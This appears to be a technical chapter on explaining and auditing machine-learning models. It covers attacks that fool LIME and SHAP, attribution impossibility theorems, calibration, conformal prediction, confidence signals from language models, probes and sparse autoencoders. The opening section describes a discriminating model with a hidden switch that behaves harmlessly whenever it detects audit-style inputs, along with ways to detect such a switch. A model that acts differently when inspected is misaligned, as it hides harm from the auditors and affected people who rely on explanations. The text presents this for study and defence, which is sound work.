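Here f is biased and ψ is harmless. The switch is an ordinary classifier trained to tell real rows of data from copies altered as LIME or SHAP would alter them.

One of their biased models used data on 6,172 defendants assessed by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The biased model predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. The harmless model used an invented feature unrelated to race. With the switch in place, LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test data. In one example, LIME's score for race went from −0.42 to 0. The combined model still matched the biased model's prediction for every real defendant.

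The attack worked less well against SHAP. Race was no longer the top-ranked feature for 84% of the defendants, and the combined model gave the same output as the biased one for 91% of them. When the harmless model used two invented features, race lost the top rank for only 67%. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which tends to spread the scores over several features when no single one explains the output.

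Changing the method's settings does little to expose the deception. It worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the number of typical rows that SHAP used as its reference. Other checks are more promising:

- Look at decisions about real people. The model has to discriminate against them for the deception to be worthwhile, and in this extreme case a simple count by race would reveal the bias. A subtler bias would require comparing many similar people.
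- Use artificial inputs that are hard to recognise. When the switch could not reliably tell them apart from real data, both methods ranked race first. Drawing missing values from similar people, as conditional SHAP does, should help.
- Try several methods. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although some built to fool SHAP also worked against LIME.
- Inspect the code, if the lender allows it, since the switch is a separate component.

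Slack and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can produce almost any gradient map they want by changing a photograph in ways too small for people to notice.

### When scores do no better than guessing

Some common questions may be impossible to answer from importance scores, even if the developer is honest and calculates the scores perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who sees the scores but cannot run the model. The user wants to know how the model behaves near one input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would lower their risk.

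The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. If a model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, linearity requires each feature's score to depend only on that feature's curve.

With a single feature, it is easy to see what goes wrong. Suppose the reference is x = 0, the real input is x = 2, and three models all output 0 at the reference and 1 at the real input:

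| Model | Score | Effect of a small increase from x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays there | 1 | No change |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls steadily | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 in all three cases. The score reflects the total change in output from the reference to the input, but doesn't show how the output would respond to a further change in the feature. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

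Here, "no better than guessing" refers to a choice between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time will be right for 70% of the models whose output rises and 30% of those whose output falls. These two rates add up to 100% however often the person answers "rises". According to the theorem, no way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total.

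The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every model the user considers possible, so it does not show that scores always mislead. It also assumes that features can take a continuous range of values, that the reference includes values outside the neighbourhood, and that the model is flexible enough. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. Linear models do not, and for them the scores give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a range of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

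A plain gradient answers the question for a very small change. For larger changes, they recommend stating the question precisely and running the model many times. For example, a lender can enter several higher incomes to see whether they would lower an applicant's risk. Applicants contesting a decision would need this "what-if" access.

### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly whether a reader can learn anything about a model's other outputs from an explanation of one output. They find that this depends on what the reader already knows about the model.

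Let F be the set of all models that fit this background knowledge. Seeing the output for an input x₀ rules out the models in F that give a different output for x₀, and seeing the explanation then rules out those that would get a different explanation. The explanation is informative if it narrows the possible outputs on other inputs. More precisely, there must be a nonzero chance that, for some random sample of inputs, the remaining models can produce fewer combinations of outputs than were possible before the explanation.

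Suppose a reader knows that a model is a straight line and that its output at x = 1 is 5. Many lines pass through that point, so the output at x = 3 could be almost anything. If the explanation adds that the gradient is 2, only one line fits, and the reader can work out that the output at x = 3 is 9.

Now suppose the model may also have tiny wiggles that never move it more than 0.01 from a straight line. A wiggle can be very steep, so the gradient at x = 1 may be unrelated to the slope of the line. For any finite list of other inputs, every set of outputs that was possible before the gradient was known is still possible when the gradient at x = 1 is 2. The gradient therefore gives no information about those outputs, even though it still accurately describes the model at x = 1.

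Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four types of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with limited steepness | Both the steepness and how quickly it changes are limited |
| SHAP, interventional version | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
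| Anchor rule with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual with no guarantee of being the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited |

The result for SHAP is surprising because its scores depend on inputs far from x₀. It holds because, with continuous features, the scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀. Other people in a random sample will almost never share an exact value with x₀, so a deep enough tree can put each of them in their own tiny region and give them any output without changing the scores for x₀.

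Features with few values leave much less room for this. The loan model has only four possible applicants. The applicant with both low income and a missed payment has a risk of 60, and the scores for the two problems are 30 and 20, measured against an applicant with neither. From these numbers, the reader can work out that the applicant with neither problem has a risk of 10, and that low income alone leads to a risk 10 points higher than a missed payment alone.

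Anchor rules without exceptions and counterfactuals known to be the nearest remain informative even for very complex models, because they guarantee something about a whole region of inputs. Everyone who meets the conditions of such an anchor rule gets the same decision. With the nearest counterfactual, no smaller change would alter the decision. In practice, software usually searches for a nearby counterfactual but cannot guarantee that it is the nearest.

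For the complex models in the table, any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations or ordinary counterfactuals is still uninformative. The same is true of anchor rules with exceptions, as long as the rules do not overlap.

These negative results concern what a reader can rule out with certainty. Training does not pick arbitrary functions, so a SHAP explanation of a deep tree may still support a reasonable guess about similar applicants. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work, and they accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code. They are more concerned about legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect explanations to be reliable. An explanation meets the definition of informative even if it narrows the possible outputs only in a tiny region, so an informative explanation may still not be very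 useful.

One proposed remedy is to publish facts about the model's complexity along with the explanation. A lender could state the maximum depth of its decision tree, or guarantee that the model's gradient stays nearly constant around the applicant's data. The tree's depth is easy to check, but the gradient guarantee may be difficult to check for a large neural network.

The theorems cover only tabular data, and the paper leaves text and language models for later work. For images, it cites earlier studies in which networks trained to resist small changes in the input often had gradients that people found easier to interpret. This fits the theory, but whether the results carry over to images is still open.

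## Predicting when the model will be wrong

Error predictions count as explanation data because they help people decide whether to rely on an output, even though they give no reasons for it. An importance map, even a perfectly faithful one, does not show whether the output is right. For example, a runway detector may respond to the correct strip of tarmac and still put the runway's edge in the wrong place.

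Several of EASA's design objectives address predicting when the model will be wrong. Under EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate its confidence in an output, based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty. It should also monitor its inputs (EXP-05) and check whether its outputs stay within specified performance limits (EXP-06) and whether its confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07). EXP-08 includes the results of this monitoring in the list of data to record, so an accident investigator can check whether a warning was active. The developer chooses the method, and the main options fail in different ways.

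### The model's own probability

Most classifiers already produce a confidence figure. They turn their class scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).

If a detector's scores are 4 for "runway" and 1 for "no runway", the probability of a runway is 95%. To see whether such figures are calibrated, a developer compares them with the observed accuracy, here for 1,000 outputs of some classifier:

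| Confidence | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 582 | 97% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 0 points |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the outputs:

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.2 points.

This looks small, but outputs marked 60% are wrong more often than right. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests looking at the largest gap instead, which is 20 points here.

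A low calibration error isn't enough either to show which outputs to check. The classifier is right 86.2% of the time overall, so a developer could get a calibration error of zero by attaching "86.2%" to every output, including the wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right outputs above wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.82 for the confidence figures in the table and 0.5, no better than chance, when every output gets 86.2%.

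Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their time were usually overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower its error measure by raising its confidence, without improving accuracy. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by one number T before the calculation above. The developer picks the T that makes the right answers most probable on a set of examples not used in training. With T = 2, the runway scores become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. The highest score stays the highest, so the accuracy does not change. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

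Temperature scaling is still in use. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) applies it to a classifier that predicts whether a language model's reasoning will end in a right answer, although that classifier was already well calibrated. A single temperature makes all the confidence figures more extreme or all of them less extreme, so it can't fully correct the table, where the 95% group needs to go up and the 60% group needs to go down. Histogram binning can do both by replacing each group's confidence with its measured accuracy, here 97%, 80% and 40%. But it needs enough examples in every group, and on images Guo and colleagues usually got better results with temperature scaling.

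Both methods assume that future inputs resemble the examples used for calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse when the inputs changed. A temperature chosen on clear-weather images may therefore be wrong for images taken in fog, when the pilot most needs an accurate confidence estimate.

### Deciding which outputs to hand to a person

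A common use of confidence is to send low-confidence outputs to a person and let the system handle the rest. The classifier in the table makes 138 errors in 1,000 outputs, a rate of 13.8%. If the 100 outputs marked 60% go to a person, 78 errors remain among the other 900, a rate of 8.7%. If the 300 outputs marked 80% go too, 18 errors remain among 600, a rate of 3%, and the person has seen 120 of the 138 errors.

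Each additional review achieves less. The first 100 reviews uncover 60 errors, the next 300 uncover another 60, and the last 600 would uncover only 18. In general, a review is worthwhile if

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the developer should send the 400 outputs with the lowest confidence to a person. Working out that number requires calibrated confidence scores. If the developer just sends the least confident 10% for review, the scores only need to rank the outputs well.

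The calculation also assumes that the reviewer corrects every error. Even then, no threshold can catch the 18 errors at 95% confidence without sending every output for review. A later section covers whether people make better decisions when they see a confidence figure.

### Several models, or a second model

Disagreement among models can reveal errors that are hard to detect from one model's confidence. A lender whose ten models split 6–4 over an applicant has more reason to check the case than one whose models all agree, and the applicant can use the split to contest a refusal. For numerical outputs, the variance of the predictions measures the disagreement. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) also lists variants that need less computation. These use a single network and measure how its output varies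 when random units are switched off or the input changes slightly.

Models that share training data or methods can all make the same mistake. Using models from different companies reduces this problem but does not remove it. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked leading models from six companies 41 questions about a synthetic collection of finance and insurance documents. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by most of the models. The automatic grader had rejected some right answers because of their wording, and a provisional regrading lowered the share to 14%. The errors were positively correlated under both gradings, so agreement among the six models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among independent sources would be.

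Another option is to train a second model to predict the size of the first one's errors. For the toy concrete network, it might predict that the strength estimate of 22 megapascals is off by about 3 megapascals. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, such models often perform poorly in practice. One difficulty is that a model that fits its training data closely makes few errors there, so the developer has to collect examples of errors on new data. Another is that both models may lack relevant information. If the strength of concrete also depends on how much water the workers added, and neither model receives that figure, the second model can't distinguish a good batch from a watery one.

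### Detecting unfamiliar input

A classifier's probabilities add up to 100% over the classes it was built for. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs must therefore divide its probability between the two even if the picture shows a truck, and it may assign 99% to "dog". A separate detector can check whether the input resembles the data used in development.

The simplest detector checks whether each input value, such as the brightness of a camera image, is within the range the developer tested. It misses impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old loan applicant with 30 years of work experience, because each value is within its own range. This is why EXP-05 mentions distribution as well as range. For images, detectors often measure how far the network's activations are from those produced by the training images, and raise a warning when the distance exceeds a cut-off.

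The cut-off determines the number of false alarms. If 1% of familiar images exceed it and the camera takes ten images a second, the pilot will see a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A higher cut-off causes fewer false alarms, but more unfamiliar images go undetected.

A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and it often makes errors on familiar ones. A runway with new markings may trigger a warning even though the detector locates it correctly. The developer can't attach a reliable probability of error to the warning because there are no results for inputs of that kind. For the pilot, the warning means that the normal confidence figure may no longer apply. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the aviation company Daedalean, covers unfamiliar input in its chapter on safety assessment, separately from its discussion of explanation methods.

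### Conformal prediction

A confidence figure can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Conformal prediction avoids relying on it directly. The method returns a set of possible answers, and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the version most people use:

1. Collect n cases that the model has not seen in training and for which the right answer is known.
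2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take as the cut-off the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

With 99 cases and a 90% target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 30%. For the photograph that a network rated 43% Samoyed and 39% crib, the set would be {Samoyed, crib}.

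If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted together. In 90 of those positions the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the right answer 90% of the time. This guarantee holds however poor the model is, but a poor model produces large sets, and a set that lists nearly every class is useless.

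Conformal prediction can also turn a rough error estimate into a range. Suppose a second model predicts an error of 3 megapascals for the concrete batch, and in past batches such predictions had to be multiplied by 1.5 to cover 90% of the real errors. The range around the predicted strength is then 22 ± 4.5, or 17.5 to 26.5 megapascals. The building site requires 30, which is above the range, so the rejection looks safe.

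The guarantee is narrower than it may seem:

- It is an average over all inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the sets are always right for the larger group and always wrong for the smaller one, they still reach 90%. Calibrating each group separately fixes this for groups the developer has thought of, but needs enough cases from each.
- It does not apply to each size of set. Sets with a single answer might be right only 80% of the time if larger sets make up for it, so a pilot who sees one answer cannot assume a 90% chance that it is right.
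- It is an average over possible calibration sets too. With 99 cases, the real rate for one particular set of cases typically differs from 90% by about three points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps it between 88% and 92%.
- It requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If the calibration images show dry runways, the guarantee says nothing about snow.

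The last condition is a serious problem in lending. Because a lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, its calibration cases are all people it approved. These people may differ systematically from those it refused, so the guarantee does not extend to refused applicants, however many cases the lender has.

### Four signals from language models

A language model can express one answer in many ways, which makes its confidence harder to define than a classifier's. Researchers use four main signals:

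| Signal | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability: how probable the exact words of the answer are | Access to the probabilities | Depends on the wording and the prompt |
| Stated confidence: a percentage the model writes when asked | Text only | Often too high |
| Agreement: how often repeated answers mean the same | Text only, but several runs | Misses errors that the model repeats |
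| Activation classifier: patterns that accompanied past errors | Access to activations, and answers marked right or wrong | Often fails on new tasks |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence are not interchangeable, because either can be well calibrated when the other is not. Most users see only the text, so they depend on the model's stated confidence and on behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer.

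**Token probabilities.** The probability of an answer depends heavily on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. For five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so a researcher could conclude that either signal was better, depending on where they measured the token probability. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the better signal switched by more than chance could explain. This helps explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. A developer should measure the probability in the same context in which the product will use it.

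Any model that produces text can state its confidence as a percentage, but the quality of these estimates varies a lot. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875.

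Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, despite answering only 70.5% correctly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence is weak because that model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied for the best score. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it does not measure calibration alone. The more useful finding is that five models would have scored better if they had expressed complete uncertainty.

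In September 2026 results from the study by Sánchez, two leading models differed in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. These answers averaged about 98% confidence, but only about 82% were right. Answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 in the same range averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy when the model received only the relevant documents, and 93.5% and 88.9% when it had to find the evidence among irrelevant files. Across all six models in this harder condition, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. The provisional regrading reduced this to about half, so the exact size of the problem is uncertain, but a reader who trusted every answer above 80% would have accepted many errors under either grading.

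Smaller models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Because their stated confidence hardly varies, it can't help anyone choose which answers to check.

**Agreement across repeated answers.** A model that answers "4 grams" every time is probably on firmer ground than one that says "4 grams", then "3 grams", then "2 grams". Simply comparing the words would overstate the differences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compare meanings:

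1. Ask the same question ten times, with random variation in the answers.
2. Group answers that imply each other, using a language model or a specialised classifier to judge this.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, this is H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k.

If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If seven are 4 grams, two are 3 grams and one is 2 grams, it is 0.80. Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30. Grouping answers by meaning takes some judgement. In one case, the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

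Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Three other methods averaged about 0.69 or 0.70: measuring the entropy of the exact wording, asking the model whether its answer was true, and using a classifier on activations. Farquhar and colleagues also extended semantic entropy to biographies by splitting each text into separate claims, generating questions that each claim would answer, and checking whether new answers agreed with the claim. The main comparison used Llama 2 and other models of its time, and later work suggests that changes in training have made agreement harder to interpret.

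In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by the share of its answers to a question that had the most common meaning. This measure was very well calibrated for base models, which have learned only to predict text. They offer a partly proved explanation. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of text, and training tends to make such easy improvements. The explanation requires the model's activations to indicate in advance how likely each meaning is. When the model writes out its reasoning first, the answer depends on steps it has not yet written. In their experiments, calibration broke down in this case and also after reinforcement learning that taught models to follow instructions. The assistants most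 people use have had such training and often reason before answering, so developers cannot assume that a 70% majority means a 70% chance of being right.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a combination of two signals, taking the model's most common answer and averaging the confidence it stated in the runs that gave that answer. The calibration error was 17.6 points on familiar types of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training for calibration reduced the errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points, which are still large for someone deciding whether to act on an answer.

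A classifier can use a model's activations to predict its errors without anyone interpreting them. A developer collects the model's answers, marks them right or wrong, and trains the classifier on the model's activations for each answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared such a classifier with a forecasting model's own stated confidence. The two ranked the predictions about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the classifier's calibration error was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the stated confidence. Predictions with a stated confidence of 93% came true only 70% of the time.

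This suggests that the activations contain a better estimate of the model's accuracy than the text does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts that estimate and then adjusts the activations so that the model states a matching figure, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

Classifiers do much worse on data unlike their training data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 classifiers and scored their rankings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best classifiers scored 0.63 on the type of data it was trained on, while the plain probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57. When the classifier's training data came from a single dataset for a different task, its score fell to 0.32,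 below the plain probability's unchanged 0.57. For long answers, the classifier's score fell from 0.32 to 0.04, and the plain probability was no better than chance.

Stacey and colleagues found that classifiers trained on data from a new task could again use the information about errors, so that information is still present. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers a geometrical explanation for why classifiers transfer poorly between tasks. A simple classifier looks for a direction in the space of activations that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the directions for different tasks are often nearly at right angles. Training on arithmetic may therefore teach a classifier little about errors in medical questions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still described transfer between datasets as a challenge. Developers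 who use a classifier should train it partly on answers from the task they care about, and compare it with the plain probability on data the classifier has not seen.

### Errors that look like knowledge

None of these signals measures truth directly, and confident, repeated errors are the hardest to catch. If all ten answers give the same wrong dose, semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten gave the right one. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where all its answers agreed. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not catch errors a model has learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions.

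Rewording a question can expose some of a model's errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that at least one equivalent wording corrects from errors that persist, with no sign of doubt, under every wording. If a new wording changes the answer, the user knows that something is wrong, but if the error persists, asking again only makes it look more credible. Models also make confident errors on questions they are able to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found such errors in several model families, and found more of them when sampling was less random. A developer who reduces this randomness to make a product more consistent may therefore also make its errors harder to detect.

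*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that "I don't know" had the same low entropy as a confident right answer, so a system that counts low entropy as success would misread honest refusals. According to the paper, a threshold chosen on a balanced set of answerable and unanswerable questions also will not carry over to a product with a different mix, so developers need to set it again with questions from their own users. For citations, the entropy signal was reversed, and only looking up the source could show whether it existed.

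## Showing what activations inside the model respond to

An engineer looking for the cause of a model's errors has to work out what individual units respond to and how they affect the output. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on many inputs and record the unit's activation for each one.
2. Collect the inputs with the highest activations.
3. Propose a description of what these inputs share.
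4. Use the description to predict the unit's activation on new inputs, and compare the predictions with the real values.
5. Switch the unit off, or turn it up, and see how the output changes.

The second unit of the toy concrete network, h₂ = max(0, t − c), shows why the last two steps matter. It responds to age only where age is high relative to the cement content. Its highest activations would probably come from the oldest batches, which could suggest the description "responds to old concrete". Further batches would soon contradict that description. A four-week-old batch with 500 kilograms of cement per cubic metre gives 0, while a two-week-old batch with 100 kilograms gives 1.

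Step 5 shows how the second unit affects the prediction. For a batch with c = 2 and t = 3, the unit has an activation of 1 and the predicted strength is 30 megapascals, just enough for the building site. Switching the unit off lowers the prediction to 28, and the software rejects the batch. Turning the activation up from 1 to 3 raises the prediction to 34.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did the same with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and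 4. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Multiplying the activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", even though that group's descriptions fitted the question as well as the others did.

The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked one factor for each group, so the experiment shows what strongly adjusting the groups can do. In a more systematic second test of 50 questions of this type, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

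Switching a unit off also requires choosing a replacement value. Zero is simplest, but it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Arora and colleagues therefore mostly used the unit's average activation, which has the same role as the reference input for feature scores.

### Synthetic images and the limits of top examples

If a unit's top examples are all photographs of cars, it might respond to wheels, roads or shiny metal. One way to separate these is to generate an image that maximises the activation, a technique called feature visualisation. The software starts from random noise, computes how the unit's activation a(x) changes with each pixel, adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for

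x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ],

where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets its strength. Simonyan and colleagues used a version of this formula for whole classes. If a unit needs only a wheel, the search has no reason to draw a road.

Without a penalty, the search in the toy network would arrive at an extremely old batch containing no cement, which is not concrete, because the activation of h₂ keeps rising as age goes up and cement goes down. In image networks, the unpenalised result tends to look like noise. The penalty makes the picture easier to recognise, but part of what the viewer sees then comes from the penalty and not from the unit. If a unit responds to two different things, the picture may also show only one of them, depending on the starting noise.

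Text is harder to optimise this way because a word can't change by a small amount. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write passages based on descriptions of a language model's neurons. The passages made the neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Top examples and synthetic inputs show only what activates a unit most strongly. Inputs that activate it more weakly can look different, and they are much more common. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that fires most strongly on text about the *Titanic*. It fires weakly on general stories about voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It also often fires when the next word will be "boat". Some of these activations had seemed unrelated to ships because the analysis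 tool used only the preceding text.

The description of a unit also depends on the choice of inputs. Its top examples from news articles may suggest a different description from its top examples in computer code, and both collections may lack the inputs that cause problems in a product.

### Probes, TCAV and whether the model uses a concept

An engineer often starts with a concept, such as stripes, rather than a unit, and wants to know whether the network represents it. The concept may be spread over many units. A linear probe is a way to find it as a direction in the space of activations. The engineer collects images with and without stripes, records the activations of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's coefficients form a vector v, and the probe gives an image a higher score for stripes the further its activations lie along v. Many of the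 classifiers that predict a language model's errors are linear probes.

A successful probe shows that information about stripes is present in the layer, but the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose the toy concrete network had a third unit equal to the cement content c, with a weight of 0 in the output. A probe could read the cement content perfectly from this unit, but switching the unit off would not change any prediction.

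TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", goes a step further by measuring whether the output is sensitive to the concept. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, set out the method:

1. Train a probe for the concept in a chosen layer and take its vector v.
2. For each of a set of inputs, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to that layer's activations. Grad-CAM uses the same kind of gradient to draw its maps.
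3. Multiply the gradient by v, unit by unit, and add up the results. The total is the input's sensitivity to the concept.
4. Report the share of inputs whose sensitivity is above zero.

If f(x) gives the layer's activations and g is the rest of the network, then

sensitivity(x) = ∇g(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of inputs with sensitivity above 0) / (number of inputs).

For example, suppose a layer has two units and its "stripes" vector is (0.6, 0.8). For one photograph of a zebra, the gradient of the "zebra" score is (2, −1), so the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This means a little more stripiness would raise the score. For another photograph, the gradient is (1, −2) and the sensitivity is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8.

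The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. A high score can also occur by chance. In the original toy concrete network, the gradient with respect to the two units is always (3, 2), so almost any vector, including a random one, gets a score of exactly 0 or 1. Users therefore need to compare a concept's score with the scores of vectors from probes trained on random sets of images.

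TCAV would correctly give the unused cement unit a score of 0. But because it relies on gradients, it will miss a concept that the network depends on if the class score has levelled off. The vector v may also represent something other than its label. If most of the striped images show animals on grass, v will partly represent grass. Bjøru and colleagues say only that people often interpret v as the concept's direction.

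A more direct test of whether the network uses a concept is to remove it from the activations and run the remaining layers. If v has length 1 and the activations are a, the edited activations are

a′ = a − (a · v) v.

If the zebra score falls, the network was using something along that direction. The engineer still has to check that it was stripes rather than grass, for example by using photos of striped objects indoors.

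### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. Examining neurons one at a time avoids this limit, but for years it did not seem to work. Cammarata recalls the most famous example of the problem, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

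The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with two neurons and five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 stand for "dog", and 1 and 0.5 stand for "apple", so the first neuron fires for both. The drawback is occasional confusion, since "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple".

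A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover the separate concepts without labels. It is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = max(0, W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The W's and b's are numbers that the SAE learns. In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|.

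The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose a layer has two units, and the SAE has learned three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations (0.6, 0.8) perfectly by using 0.6 of the first feature and 0.8 of the second, for a penalty of 1.4λ, or by using 1 of the third feature alone, for a penalty of λ. The second term therefore favours the single feature, which researchers hope corresponds to a single concept. A larger λ makes the lists of features shorter and the rebuilt activations less accurate.

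Real SAEs are much wider. The ones Arora and colleagues used for comparison had eight features for every value in the activations they reconstructed. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, using the same procedure as for neurons.

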